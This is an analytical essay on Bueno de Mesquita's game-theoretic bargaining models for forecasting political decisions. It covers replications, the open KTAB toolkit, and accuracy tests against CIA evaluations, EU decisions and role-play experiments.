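For the emission standards, Bueno de Mesquita reported a forecast delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.833 years. Both forecasts were closer to it than the weighted mean of 7.39 or the initial median of 7, so the rounds of bargaining seem to have made the forecast more accurate in this case.

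### Rebuilding the model

Bueno de Mesquita didn't publish his computer code. He told the *New York Times* in 2009 that his former firm owned it, but that he had set out the mathematics in enough papers and books for anyone to replicate something close to his work. But Scholz and colleagues found that a 1997 article, which looked like the most complete account, contained errors and contradicted earlier ones. For instance, the article reversed the subscripts in the risk formula, so that a stakeholder's exposure would depend on whom it could challenge instead of on who could challenge it.

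Scholz and colleagues began their replication with three graphs from the 1994 publication, which show the contests from the viewpoints of Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Each graph plots the other states by what the focal state expects to gain from challenging them and what they expect to gain from challenging the focal state. The published graphs show country names but not exact points, so the researchers counted a result as reproduced if the country fell in the same quadrant, meaning that both expected utilities had the same signs as in the original.

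By this standard they matched the Belgian and French graphs completely. The original Dutch graph didn't match their results for the Netherlands but did match those for Luxembourg, and they concluded that the original was wrong. They put the probability of placing nine countries correctly by chance at (¼)⁹, or about four in a million.

That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence. In both the Belgian and French graphs, two of the nine countries sat exactly at the origin, which is in no quadrant. The other seven weren't independent, since several shared a position and faced the same coalitions. Matching signs also show only that the reconstruction correctly identifies who would challenge whom. How far anyone moves depends on the sizes of the expected utilities, which couldn't be checked against the graphs.

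The forecasts themselves matched less well. The table shows the median and mean positions that Scholz and colleagues obtained over eight rounds.

| Round | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The reconstruction's first-round result is close to the published 8.35. After that, the published forecast settles at 9.05, while the reconstruction stays at 9.9 for four rounds, falls to 7.4 and rises again. Scholz and colleagues found nothing in the algorithm that would make the forecast settle.

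The forecast therefore depends heavily on when the bargaining stops. Stopping after the seventh round would have given an almost exact forecast, but stopping one round earlier would have put it about 1.4 years out, no better than the weighted mean. Stopping once the median no longer moved would have given a forecast of 9.9 years, more than a year too late. The mean hardly changes from round to round, and Scholz and colleagues were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita preferred the median.

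The 1994 publication also gives no value for Q, and Scholz and colleagues reproduced its graphs with Q at 1. When they set it to 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants in the Dutch graph. Lowering Q can lead a stakeholder to do nothing instead of challenging a rival, because the rival may move closer without being challenged. Bueno de Mesquita has used both values in print. In 2011 he gave 0.5 as the default when there is no independent measure, although the value that reproduced his own 1994 example was 1.

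The reconstruction also failed on the 1997 article's example, which concerned the price of oil at which Saudi Arabia should cut production and had stakeholders ranging from the Saudi royal family to Iran and the United States. With Q at either value, the results were "wildly different" from the published ones, although the 1994 and 1997 accounts of the model differ only in their examples. Scholz and colleagues concluded that building software agents on the model would be premature, but conceded that they had confirmed Bueno de Mesquita's claim that people could replicate something close to it.

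### A second reconstruction

Eftekhari and Rahimi (2014), in *Preana*, had more success with the oil example. They calculated a separate Q for each pair, reasoning that a rival keeps its position only if it wins its contests with everyone else. Their stakeholders also learn, becoming more cautious towards a rival after a failed challenge and bolder after a successful one. Their program forecast a price of 13.11, compared with Bueno de Mesquita's 13.00, and 8.15 years for the emission standards, compared with his 8.35.

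The oil result is the more impressive of the two. The initial positions ranged only from 12.85 to 14.25, with a weighted mean of 13.62 and a weighted median of 13.75, so the program had to move the outcome a long way to get near 13.00.

But the agreement doesn't show that Eftekhari and Rahimi recovered the original algorithm. They added the learning rule themselves and chose its strength by experiment, after finding that the workable values differed between problems. Their formula for Q is also flawed, because for each contest it adds the probability that the rival wins to the probability that its opponent doesn't resist, although these events can overlap. A rival with an even chance against an opponent whose salience is 0.2 gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which can't be a probability. The correct figure would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

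Other researchers have built variants instead of exact copies. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) lists several earlier attempts at replication, including Jesse's dissertation *Forecasting the Future of Iran* (2011). It also says that nobody can replicate Senturion, the related model used on Iraq, from public sources, because its mathematics is proprietary. Lucas and Payne, in *Usefulness of Agent-Based Simulation in Testing Collective Decision-Making Models*, complain that the code for such models is seldom available and that written descriptions rarely specify a program completely.

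Lucas and Payne rebuilt four models of collective decisions and ran the same calculations with different numbers of decimal places. The oil example shows why the precision matters. The stakeholders who prefer 13.75 to 13.90 have a combined weight of 5.2275, and those who prefer 13.90 have 5.225. If a programmer rounds each stakeholder's weight to two decimals, the totals become 5.23 and 5.24, and the winning position changes.

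### Making the model less brittle

One remedy is to replace the winner-takes-all vote with a probability. The model in *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* gives each of two positions a chance of winning proportional to its support. In the emissions example, seven years would beat ten with probability 34.1 ÷ 67.7 = 0.504. Raising the UK's salience from 90 to 94 would lower this to 0.499, whereas the same change reverses the result under the original rule. *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (2015) recommends probabilistic elections partly because expected utilities then change smoothly with the inputs.

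In the same family of models, a stakeholder no longer assumes that others share its attitude to risk, but estimates a rival's attitude by starting from its own and adjusting halfway towards the rival's true one. Psychologists have observed this pattern when people estimate unfamiliar quantities.

Another remedy is to run the model many times with different inputs. Bueno de Mesquita does this to put a range around his forecasts, and says that it works for both the old model and the new one. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* reports such a test on how far China would reform its state oil company. Experts had placed President Xi Jinping at 20 on a scale from no change to a break-up of the company. When his starting position was moved from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, the mean final position stayed between 35 and 50, so an error in the position of the most powerful person in the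 system made limited difference.

However, simple arithmetic explains much of that stability. Xi had 60 of the 551 points of exercised power, so moving him from one end of the scale to the other shifts the initial weighted mean by only 11 points. Varying the experts' scores also doesn't test the effect of the model's own settings, such as the choice of 1 or 0.5 for Q.

### When the scale measures support for an insurgency

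Years are a natural scale because the gap between four and seven is the same as the gap between seven and ten, and each number has a clear meaning. Modelers have to invent a scale for support of a foreign army or an insurgency, and the model's arithmetic then treats a move from 25 to 50 as equal to a move from 50 to 75. But the step from sympathy to supplying food may not be the same size as the step from supplying food to planting bombs.

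This assumption affects which side a group backs. In the invented Iraqi example, al-Sadr's followers stand at 50, Saddam's security services at 5 and the politicians back from exile at 90. The followers are 45 points from the security services and 40 from the politicians, so they would back the politicians in a contest between the two. If the experts had described the same situation in the same words but scored the security services at 15, the distance would be 35 and the followers would back the security services.

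The winning position also means something different in the Iraqi example. The ten governments in the emissions example had to agree on one date for all of them, but Iraqis don't collectively adopt an attitude to the occupation. The security services could go on fighting at position 5 while the weighted median stayed at 50, or neutrality. A forecaster interested in insurgency therefore has to look at where each faction ends up. The emissions example offers little evidence about how well the model predicts that, because only the common outcome was compared with reality.

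Wise and colleagues also restrict their models to decisions that people make by coordinating with and influencing one another. This excludes market prices, for example, which result from many separate choices. The models therefore suit negotiations between faction leaders better than they suit thousands of former soldiers deciding one by one whether to join a militia, unless the analyst can treat the soldiers as a single stakeholder.

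In the model, "conflict" means only that two stakeholders each expect to gain by challenging the other. The word comes from the model's origins in Bueno de Mesquita's work on wars between states, and the program applies it equally to Greece and the Netherlands arguing about exhaust fumes. The other labels can also describe violent situations. A village that capitulates to an insurgent group may do so because the group has threatened to kill its leaders, and two armies in stalemate may still be shelling each other. Since the formulas don't include casualties or other losses from fighting, an analyst who wants to forecast violence needs other evidence about which factions have weapons and when they would use them.

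## How do later bargaining models handle threats, resolve and uncertainty?

In the expected utility model, a challenger that fails loses only its position. Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model adds the costs of making threats, resisting them and giving in to them, and assumes each stakeholder is unsure how its rivals will react. He designed it to forecast whether a dispute ends in agreement, breakdown or the use of force, and on what terms.

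### A game of offers and threats

In each round, every stakeholder plays a separate game with every other. Nobody knows who will move first, so the program solves the game for each pair twice, once from each side. With ten stakeholders, it solves 90 games a round.

Suppose a government opens by making a proposal to a rebel movement. The rebels can accept it or make a counterproposal. If they counter, the government either offers a compromise or tries to coerce them. Rebels who face coercion can back down or resist, and resistance leads to what Bueno de Mesquita calls a costly clash. Offering a compromise also carries some risk, because the rebels may respond with coercion of their own.

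A government loses utility when it uses coercion, and loses a further amount if the rebels resist. The rebels lose one amount if they resist and a different amount if they give in.

Neither side knows the other's type. A hawk would rather coerce a rival than compromise, and a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory player fights back against coercion, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each player has one trait from each pair, which makes four types and 16 possible pairings. Each side starts by assuming a 0.5 probability that the other is a hawk and a 0.5 probability that it is retaliatory. It then updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever type was more likely to act as the rival just did.

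As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose retaliatory rebels would answer the government's proposal with a counterproposal 80% of the time, and pacific rebels 40% of the time. If the rebels make a counterproposal, the probability that they are retaliatory becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = ⅔.

Suppose also that the government's payoff, after costs, is 0.90 if the rebels surrender, 0.30 if there is a clash and 0.55 if it offers a compromise. Under the government's starting belief, coercion has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60, so it would threaten the rebels. After the counterproposal, the expected payoff of coercion falls to ⅔ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.90 = 0.50, so the government offers a compromise.

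The model therefore includes one of Fearon's explanations of war, private information about the costs of fighting. Bueno de Mesquita reports that his forecasts became less accurate when he removed this uncertainty. But all the players know each other's influence, so the model can't represent a war that begins because rebels have secretly obtained weapons and the government underestimates their strength.

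### What the author fixed by rule of thumb

Game theory determines the players' choices within each game and how their beliefs change. It also determines the size of proposals, since a proposer asks for as much as it can without making the other side prefer coercion to compromise. Bueno de Mesquita set most of the rest of the model by rules of thumb, some of which he calls arbitrary.

The starting beliefs of 0.5 are one example. He also uses 0.5 when a stakeholder makes a move that the equilibrium rules out, because Bayes' rule is then undefined.

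The rules for estimating the four costs are more important, but he didn't publish them. He wrote only that they are consistent with the assumptions of *War and Reason*, his 1992 book with David Lalman, and that other people's rules would probably work as well as his. In the illustration, however, the costs determine whether the government makes a threat. If a clash were worth 0.15 to the government instead of 0.30, coercion would be worth 0.525 at the starting belief, and the government would offer a compromise whatever the rebels did.

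Resolve is a new input, which experts score from 0 to 100. The scale runs in the opposite direction from its name: 0 means that a stakeholder refuses any compromise, and 100 that it would accept any outcome to get an agreement. One use of the score is in calculating how a stakeholder values a rival's approach:

(1 − gap in positions²)^θ × (1 − gap in resolve²)^β

Both gaps are fractions of the full scale, and the exponents set how much each one matters. Two ideologues who both score 0 therefore count as perfectly matched in resolve, although neither will compromise with the other.

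Resolve also determines which proposals count as credible. A proposal is credible only if the move it requires, as a percentage of the scale, is smaller than the target's resolve score, unless coercion would make the target give in. In the earlier Iraqi example, the old army stood at 35. If its resolve score were 20, a US proposal to move to 60 wouldn't be credible, but one to move to 50 would.

The army's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives. If the United States, with a weight of 70, proposed 50 and Saddam's security services, with a weight of 38, proposed 25, the army would move to about 41. The forecast for the whole dispute is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, averaged with the means from the rounds just before and after. This should make the forecast vary less between rounds than the old model's median. Influence, salience and resolve also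 change from round to round, again by rules that Bueno de Mesquita did not set out.

Bargaining stops when the program projects that the stakeholders' total payoff will fall in the next round, or that their total utility, which also counts contests in which they are only third parties, will fall. This is an odd rule for self-interested agents, because a militia that profits from smuggling has no reason to stop fighting just because everyone else is losing.

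Players also look only one round ahead. Bueno de Mesquita argues that real negotiators don't know how many rounds there will be, and he found it impossible to solve the game for all possible groups of players over many rounds. But looking only one round ahead leaves out most commitment problems. Rebels in the model can't foresee in the third round that the government will attack them in the sixth, so they can't refuse to disarm for that reason. Walter considers this kind of fear the main obstacle to ending civil wars.

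The newer model includes a costly clash, so it can represent violence, which the older one could not. Bueno de Mesquita's published tests on European Union decisions measure only how close the policy forecasts came to the actual outcomes, so they don't show whether the model predicts clashes correctly.

### An open toolkit

A model is hard to check when its rules are undisclosed. By contrast, Wise and colleagues at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC), an energy research institute in Riyadh, released the code of their KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB) free of charge. They intended it for programmers who want to build their own models and for analysts who want to run existing ones.

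KTAB's main bargaining model has no separate score for resolve. It infers a stakeholder's willingness to compromise from its position, much as the expected utility model infers its attitude to risk. The stakeholder whose position is most likely to win gets a value R of 1, and the one whose position is least likely to win gets 0. The utility of an outcome at distance d is then

(1 − d) × (1 + R × d).

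A stakeholder who gives up a tenth of the scale loses 0.10 if R is 0, but only 0.01 if R is 1. Isolated stakeholders are therefore the most reluctant to compromise, although stronger rivals may still force them to move.

Wise, Lester and Efird (2016), in *Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB*, extend the model to disputes over several issues at once. Each stakeholder has a separate salience for each issue, and distance takes these into account:

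d² = sum of (salience × gap)² ÷ sum of salience²

Suppose a rebel movement gives autonomy a salience of 0.6 and an amnesty for its fighters 0.2. An offer that falls short by 0.1 on autonomy and 0.8 on the amnesty is 0.27 from the rebels' position. Swapping the shortfalls raises the distance to 0.76. A government that cares more about denying the amnesty than about autonomy could therefore make a deal with these rebels. A model that places actors on a single line from hostility to support might fail to identify that deal.

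When one stakeholder targets another, the program searches for bargains that both prefer to an open contest. It then selects the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. In the earlier example of the province, where the government expected 0.50 from war and the rebels 0.25, the government would get 0.625 and the rebels 0.375. If no bargain is better for both sides than a contest, each demands that the other adopt its position.

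A stakeholder that receives several proposals moves to one of them at random, with better odds for those that have stronger support. KTAB can also give probabilities for the outcome of the whole dispute. It treats the group as having a current favourite that other options can displace, and calculates how often each option would be the favourite in the long run. In the emissions example, if every alternative is equally likely to be the next challenger, the initial positions give seven years a probability of 39%, ten years 36% and four years 25%. Under the original rule, seven years would be the winner. The percentages depend on the assumption that an option with twice the support is twice as likely to win, which may not be true in real politics.

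KTAB can also represent persuasion. In its simpler models, stakeholders change the positions they advocate but keep their preferences. In the version that Wise, Lester and Efird describe, a stakeholder that moves also comes to regard its new position as the best one. This assumption may suit officials who adopt the view of a faction they have joined. It is risky for insurgents, because a movement that accepts a ceasefire under pressure may still want what it was fighting for and take up arms again when it can.

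Another extension lets stakeholders disagree about what a policy would do. In *Toward the Integration of Policymaking Models and Economic Models*, Wise and Efird simulate bargaining over taxes and subsidies on exports. Each industry and each factor of production, such as labour, judges a proposal by the share of national income it expects. The industries consider future growth, while the factors of production ignore the effects on investment, so the two groups expect different results from the same policy.

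When Wise and colleagues discuss whether KTAB has been tested, they say that, like linear regression, it is a method for building models, and that each model has to be tested separately. They add that researchers have tested models of this type on several hundred years of European wars, all votes in the US Congress and several thousand policy analyses. But success in explaining how members of Congress vote doesn't show that KTAB's rules for bargaining and persuasion are correct.

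### Reform of China's oil industry

*Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* applied KTAB to Chinese state oil, using scores from expert interviews in the third quarter of 2014. One question was how far China would open oil and gas production to private companies. President Xi Jinping had the most influence, but the experts thought he cared more about other matters, so his weight was 30 out of a total of 400, compared with 42 for Premier Li Keqiang. The US government, with a weight of only 4, started at 100, the most open policy, and moved its position to 20 in the first turn. After ten turns the stakeholders' positions were between about 15 and 45. The members of the Politburo Standing Committee in the simulation had gathered around 30, which meant allowing private companies in only as government-approved exceptions.

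The other question was how far to reform the state oil company, the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC). On the scale from no change to a break-up, 30 meant fair bidding for service contracts and 60 meant the loss of major assets such as pipelines. The simulation predicted an outcome between 20 and 40. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* calls this surprising, because the experts who supplied the scores expected substantial reform.

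The forecast had no deadline, so it is hard to score. In 2020 CNPC's listed subsidiary transferred its main pipelines to a new state company, PipeChina, an outcome close to 60 on the scale. The transfer came six years after the interviews, while Senturion's builders expected such forecasts to be useful for two years. Still, the experts' expectation of substantial reform was closer to what happened than the simulation's result.

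### Learning from failed offers

Preana, the reconstruction by Eftekhari and Rahimi that came close to the published oil forecast, bases its learning rule on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the payoffs of earlier ones. In a simple version, the program moves its estimate part of the way towards each new result. For example, if a faction expected a gain of 0.40 from challenging the army, gained only 0.10 and adjusted halfway, it would expect 0.25 next time.

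This differs from Bayesian learning. The government in the earlier illustration could learn from the rebels' counterproposal before anyone had used force, but only because it knew how each type of rebel would behave. Preana's stakeholders need only their own results, but they have to make mistakes first. A failed offer does little harm in a negotiation over exhaust fumes, while a small insurgent group may not survive its first failed attack.

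Eftekhari and Rahimi report reproducing Bueno de Mesquita's results with over 90% accuracy in every example they took from his publications. This figure measures agreement with another model, so it would be just as high if both models were wrong about the outcome. Their other test, on Iran's presidential election of June 2013, allowed a comparison with a real event. But their paper appeared in August 2014, so it isn't a public record of a forecast made before the election, and a single election can't establish a model's accuracy.

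A patent application by Rahimi, Bozorgzadeh and Eftekhari (2017), *Predictive Analytics Solution Support Method And System*, describes a later system called Potentia. It can take its inputs from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. For an international conflict, Potentia selects the countries that the relevant reports mention most often. It measures salience by how often each country initiates an event related to the issue, and influence partly by a published ranking of national military strength.

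This replaces the experts' biases with those of news coverage. The method would be hard to apply to an insurgency, because a clandestine group may avoid publicity until it attacks, and a ranking of national armed forces doesn't include militias. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the inputs of such models can greatly change the prediction.

### Uncertainty in the experts' scores

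In *Real time, time series forecasting of inter- and intra-state political conflict* (2011), Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt objected that Bueno de Mesquita's models "do not account for experts' uncertainty" about influence, salience and resolve, and leave out random elements in how agents value outcomes. They used statistical models that allow for uncertainty to forecast conflict between Israelis and Palestinians in 2010.

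Bueno de Mesquita replied that his published work had dealt with uncertain inputs for more than ten years. He runs his models repeatedly with varied scores and commonly reports a range that contains 95% of the results, which answers the claim that the models can't account for experts' doubts.

But the range is only as reliable as the assumptions about how wrong the experts might be. Suppose ten equally weighted stakeholders each have a position that the experts typically misjudge by 10 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the mean position is typically wrong by only about 3 points. If the experts share a belief that makes them misjudge all ten positions in the same direction, the mean is wrong by the full 10, and varying each score separately would produce a range that is much too narrow. Varying the scores also doesn't reveal a faction that the experts left off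 the list.

The reply also doesn't address the complaint about random elements. A faction leader may respond differently to the same offer on different days, even if the experts' scores are accurate. KTAB allows for some of this variation by choosing among competing proposals at random.

Uncertainty about the rules of thumb is another problem. Bueno de Mesquita kept his rules fixed in his 2011 tests and left varying them to future work. KTAB makes such checks easier by offering, for example, three ranges for attitudes to risk and three assumptions about how well stakeholders judge each other's attitudes. An analyst can run all nine combinations and see whether the forecast changes.

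A more direct test would be to count how often real outcomes fell inside these 95% ranges across many forecasts. If only 60% did, the ranges would be too narrow, whatever the reason. Bueno de Mesquita reported the size of the model's errors in his 2011 tests, but not how often the outcomes fell within its ranges.

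## How accurate have bargaining models been on policy decisions?

Bueno de Mesquita's models have a reputation for being right 90% of the time. The host who introduced his 2009 talk, published by the Carnegie Council as *The Predictioneers Game*, repeated the figure and credited him with predicting the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Persian Gulf War. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst who evaluated the expected utility model for the agency and published his results in 1995 and 2002.

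### The CIA evaluations

Feder compared the forecasts of the expected utility model, which he called Policon, with actual events and with the forecasts of the analysts who had supplied its inputs. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, he counted a forecast as "on target" if it was close to the right outcome, and as a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. Policon and the analysts were both on target about 90% of the time, but Policon hit the bull's eye in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts.

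Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, concluded from the first pair of figures that the model did no better than the experts. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the second pair, which came from the same 1995 study. His objection is reasonable, because a minister deciding how to respond to a foreign government's new policy needs to know more than its general direction.

Feder also reported that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right. This is hard to reconcile with his other figures. If Policon was exactly right in every disagreement, it and the analysts must have disagreed only in the 30% of cases where it was exactly right and they were not. In another 30% both were exactly right, and in the remaining 40% both gave the same inexact answer. A numerical model and an analyst's judgement are unlikely to match that often by chance, so Feder probably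 counted only some differences as disagreements.

Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy. The results depend heavily on how close a forecast must be to count as correct. If any forecast within 25 points of the outcome counted, a forecaster who always answered 50 would be correct whenever the outcome fell between 25 and 75, as many compromises do. The number of cases is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita gives it as more than 1,700 in one 2011 publication, but in his chapter for the National Research Council that year he says that Feder tested the model more than 1,200 times. The CIA has declassified some of the questions but not when it asked them, so outsiders can't check the answers.

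Feder's published comparison, as Bueno de Mesquita reports it, also lacks a simple baseline, such as a mean of the analysts' position scores weighted by their scores for influence and salience. The model's 60% would be more impressive if that mean had scored 30%. Without that comparison, the agency couldn't know how much the bargaining calculations added, though Feder thought it underused such models because its analysts regarded them as a job for methodologists.

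### Tests on European Union decisions

Thomson and colleagues made that comparison in *The European Union Decides* (2006), testing a range of models on 162 European Union issues, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. For decisions that required unanimity, they gave every party equal influence. For most others, they used the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often each party turns a losing coalition into a winning one across every possible order in which the parties could join.

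Christopher Achen, one of the book's editors, found that the weighted mean of the parties' initial positions did about as well as any of the complex models, or better, although in the emissions example the rounds of bargaining had brought the forecast closer to the outcome than the weighted mean was. Across 162 issues, Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model did much worse than the mean, though an earlier and smaller set of European tests, published in 1994, had favoured it.

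He then ran his newer model, which includes threats and resolve, on the same issues and on nine others for which experts had scored resolve. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the outcomes, in points on the scale, when all parties have equal influence.

| Method | Nine issues: median error | Nine issues: mean error | 162 issues: median error | 162 issues: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
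| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Weighted mean | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median | 20.0 | 29.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Old (expected utility) model | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | not tested | not tested | not reported | 19.5 |

The 90% claim is based on the old model, whose mean error here is about eight points larger than that of a simple average on the 162 issues and about ten points larger on the nine.

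The new model does best on the nine issues. Bueno de Mesquita says its median error is about 50% smaller than that of the weighted mean, but the figures give a reduction of 38%. Because there are only nine issues and the errors vary widely among them, each mean error is uncertain by about three points, which is also the difference between the mean errors of 8.9 and 11.8.

The new model also used the experts' resolve scores, which the weighted average lacked. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced these scores with 50 for everyone, the model's median error on the nine issues rose from 7.7 to 16.0 and its mean error from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice the weighted average's. With Thomson and colleagues' influence scores, its median error rose only to 10.1, below the average's 12.5, but its mean error rose to 21.9. Without the resolve scores, the model made some much larger mistakes than the average did.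 A fairer comparison would be with an average that also used resolve, for instance by giving extra weight to parties that refuse to move, but Bueno de Mesquita didn't test one. He also doesn't say when the experts scored resolve. If they already knew how the disputes had ended, they may have remembered the losers as more flexible than they had seemed at the time.

No resolve scores exist for the 162 issues, so the new model used a score of 50 for every actor. It still had a smaller median error than the weighted mean, though their mean errors were almost the same. All the methods had mean errors well above their medians because a minority of forecasts were very far off. The new model is therefore slightly better for a forecaster who wants to be close most of the time, but has no advantage over the weighted mean for one who worries about large mistakes.

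### Why an average does so well

A version of the Nash bargaining solution that Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested in 2010 had the lowest mean error on the 162 issues, 19.5. KTAB uses the same rule to choose between bargains, and the 2010 test measured gains against having no agreement.

Suppose one government wants an outcome of 0 but would accept anything below 60 to avoid a breakdown, and another wants 100 but would accept anything above 20. If the outcome is x, their gains are 60 − x and x − 20. The product of these gains is largest at x = 40, where each government gains 20. At x = 50, the gains would be 10 and 30, and the product would fall from 400 to 300. The outcome of 40 is closer to what the first government wants because that government has less to lose from a breakdown.

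The version that did best takes salience into account. Modellers usually do this by raising each party's gain to a power that reflects its weight. If the second government cares twice as much, we maximise (60 − x) × (x − 20)², and the solution moves from 40 to about 47.

This helps to explain Achen's finding. Suppose a party loses K if talks break down and d² if they produce an outcome at distance d from its position, so that it gains K − d² from an agreement. With weights w, maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising

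sum of w × log(K − d²).

When a breakdown would be far worse than any agreement, log(K − d²) is close to log K − d²/K. The best outcome then minimises the weighted sum of squared distances, which makes it the weighted mean. So if all the governments badly want a deal, they can bargain shrewdly and still end up near the weighted mean. Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that the weighted mean itself depends on theory, because theories of bargaining are the reason for using influence and salience as weights.

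Schneider and colleagues' version had a lower mean error than the new model under all four combinations of EU procedure and voting rule they examined. They didn't report median errors, so we can't tell whether their version was more accurate on typical issues or just had fewer very large errors.

### Is the European Union the wrong setting?

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European data are a poor test of his models. EU governments negotiate constantly and can trade a concession on one issue for support on another, while his models treat each dispute separately and allow for coercion.

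To test this, he picked out two groups of issues on which he expected more real conflict. On 37 of the 162 issues, the EU had no established policy to fall back on if talks failed. The other group was 111 issues that concerned new proposals rather than amendments to existing laws. The table gives the mean errors, first with equal influence for all parties and then with Thomson and colleagues' mixture of equal influence and the power index.

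| Issues | Influence scores | New model | Weighted mean | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 with no fallback policy | Equal | 16.9 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| 37 with no fallback policy | Mixed | 19.7 | 19.7 | 28.2 |
| 111 new proposals | Equal | 23.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| 111 new proposals | Mixed | 28.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| All 162 | Equal | 22.8 | 22.5 | 30.2 |
| All 162 | Mixed | 25.8 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

The new model slightly outperforms the weighted mean in both groups when members are given equal influence, but with the mixed scores it ties in one group and loses in the other. Bueno de Mesquita prefers equal influence because he sees the EU as so cooperative that its members treat each other with more or less equal respect. But he chose the 37 issues because they were the least cooperative, so this reasoning applies least to them, and they are also the cases that most favor his model.

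His defence is even weaker for the old model. Calculating from the table, its mean error on the other 125 issues, with equal influence, was about 30.4, seven points higher than the weighted mean's 23.4. On the 37 issues that should have suited it better, the gap was ten points. The new model follows the pattern he expected. Its error was 2.5 points lower than the weighted mean's on the 37 issues and about one point higher on the rest.

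The group of 111 issues is a weak test because 82 of them had a fallback policy. On the 37 issues, the simple weighted median had the lowest median error, 5.0 compared with 8.2 for the new model, but it also made some very large errors.

Bueno de Mesquita also used a regression that selects whichever forecasts best explain the outcomes. It selected the new model in both groups and the weighted mean for the full set, and did the same when he dropped the 63 of 162 issues on which the two gave identical forecasts. This is some evidence that the new model adds information when parties are in sharper conflict. But this procedure can pick one of two similar forecasts because of a slight difference, and the regressions used only equal influence.

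Setting resolve to 50 handicapped the new model throughout, so it may perform better than these figures suggest. The only evidence of how much better comes from the nine issues with full data, and these are EU issues, so they can't show how the model performs when one side might use force.

### Game theorists and role-players

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, studied whether knowing game theory helps people predict how real conflicts will end, rather than testing a particular model. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he gave 21 game theorists descriptions of six conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. Some students answered the same questions using their own judgement. Others role-played the negotiations, and their decisions counted as the forecasts.

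The game theorists were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for students using their own judgement and 64% for role-players. The game theorists did very well on one of the six conflicts, which involved no interaction between opposing parties. On the other five, they were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the students and 61% for the role-players.

Several commentators objected. Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, identified the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast and added three conflicts of those kinds. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for these three and the earlier five, after some changes to the coding.

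| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek public support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
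| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts, averaging 39%, but they scored the same as the students overall. Role-play did best on all eight conflicts. Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had guessed that game theorists would be right about half the time and role-players about 40% of the time.

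Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the first study's design had, if anything, favoured game theory. He wasn't neutral, because he had used role-play for forecasting since the 1980s and three of the conflicts came from his own research. But the second study supports him on one point, since the game theorists' small lead over the students disappeared.

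These experiments are weak evidence about the accuracy of Bueno de Mesquita's models. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and the game theorists did not have to build a model or collect scores for influence and salience. Most of the forecasts took less than 40 minutes. Green found that forecasts that took longer were no more accurate, and neither were those of more experienced game theorists. But spending an extra half-hour on a short description cannot replace interviewing experts on a country.

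Only the dispute over the Euphrates could have led to war. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was threatening to bomb it, and both countries had massed troops on their border. Six of the game theorists' eight forecasts were right, as were nine of the ten from role-plays. There were too few forecasts to show which method predicts war better.

The broader result is still a problem for formal models. Students who knew no game theory, and probably had no experience with the kinds of parties involved, produced better forecasts by reacting to each other than specialists did by reasoning about how the parties should react. Role-play is labour-intensive, since the first study needed about six people for every forecast, but it includes anger, misunderstanding and other reactions that a modeller has to leave out or specify as rules.

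### The exchange with Tetlock

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) showed that political experts are poor forecasters, and Bueno de Mesquita agrees. He says experts know many facts but aren't trained to turn them into predictions. The two disagree about what this implies for Bueno de Mesquita's models.

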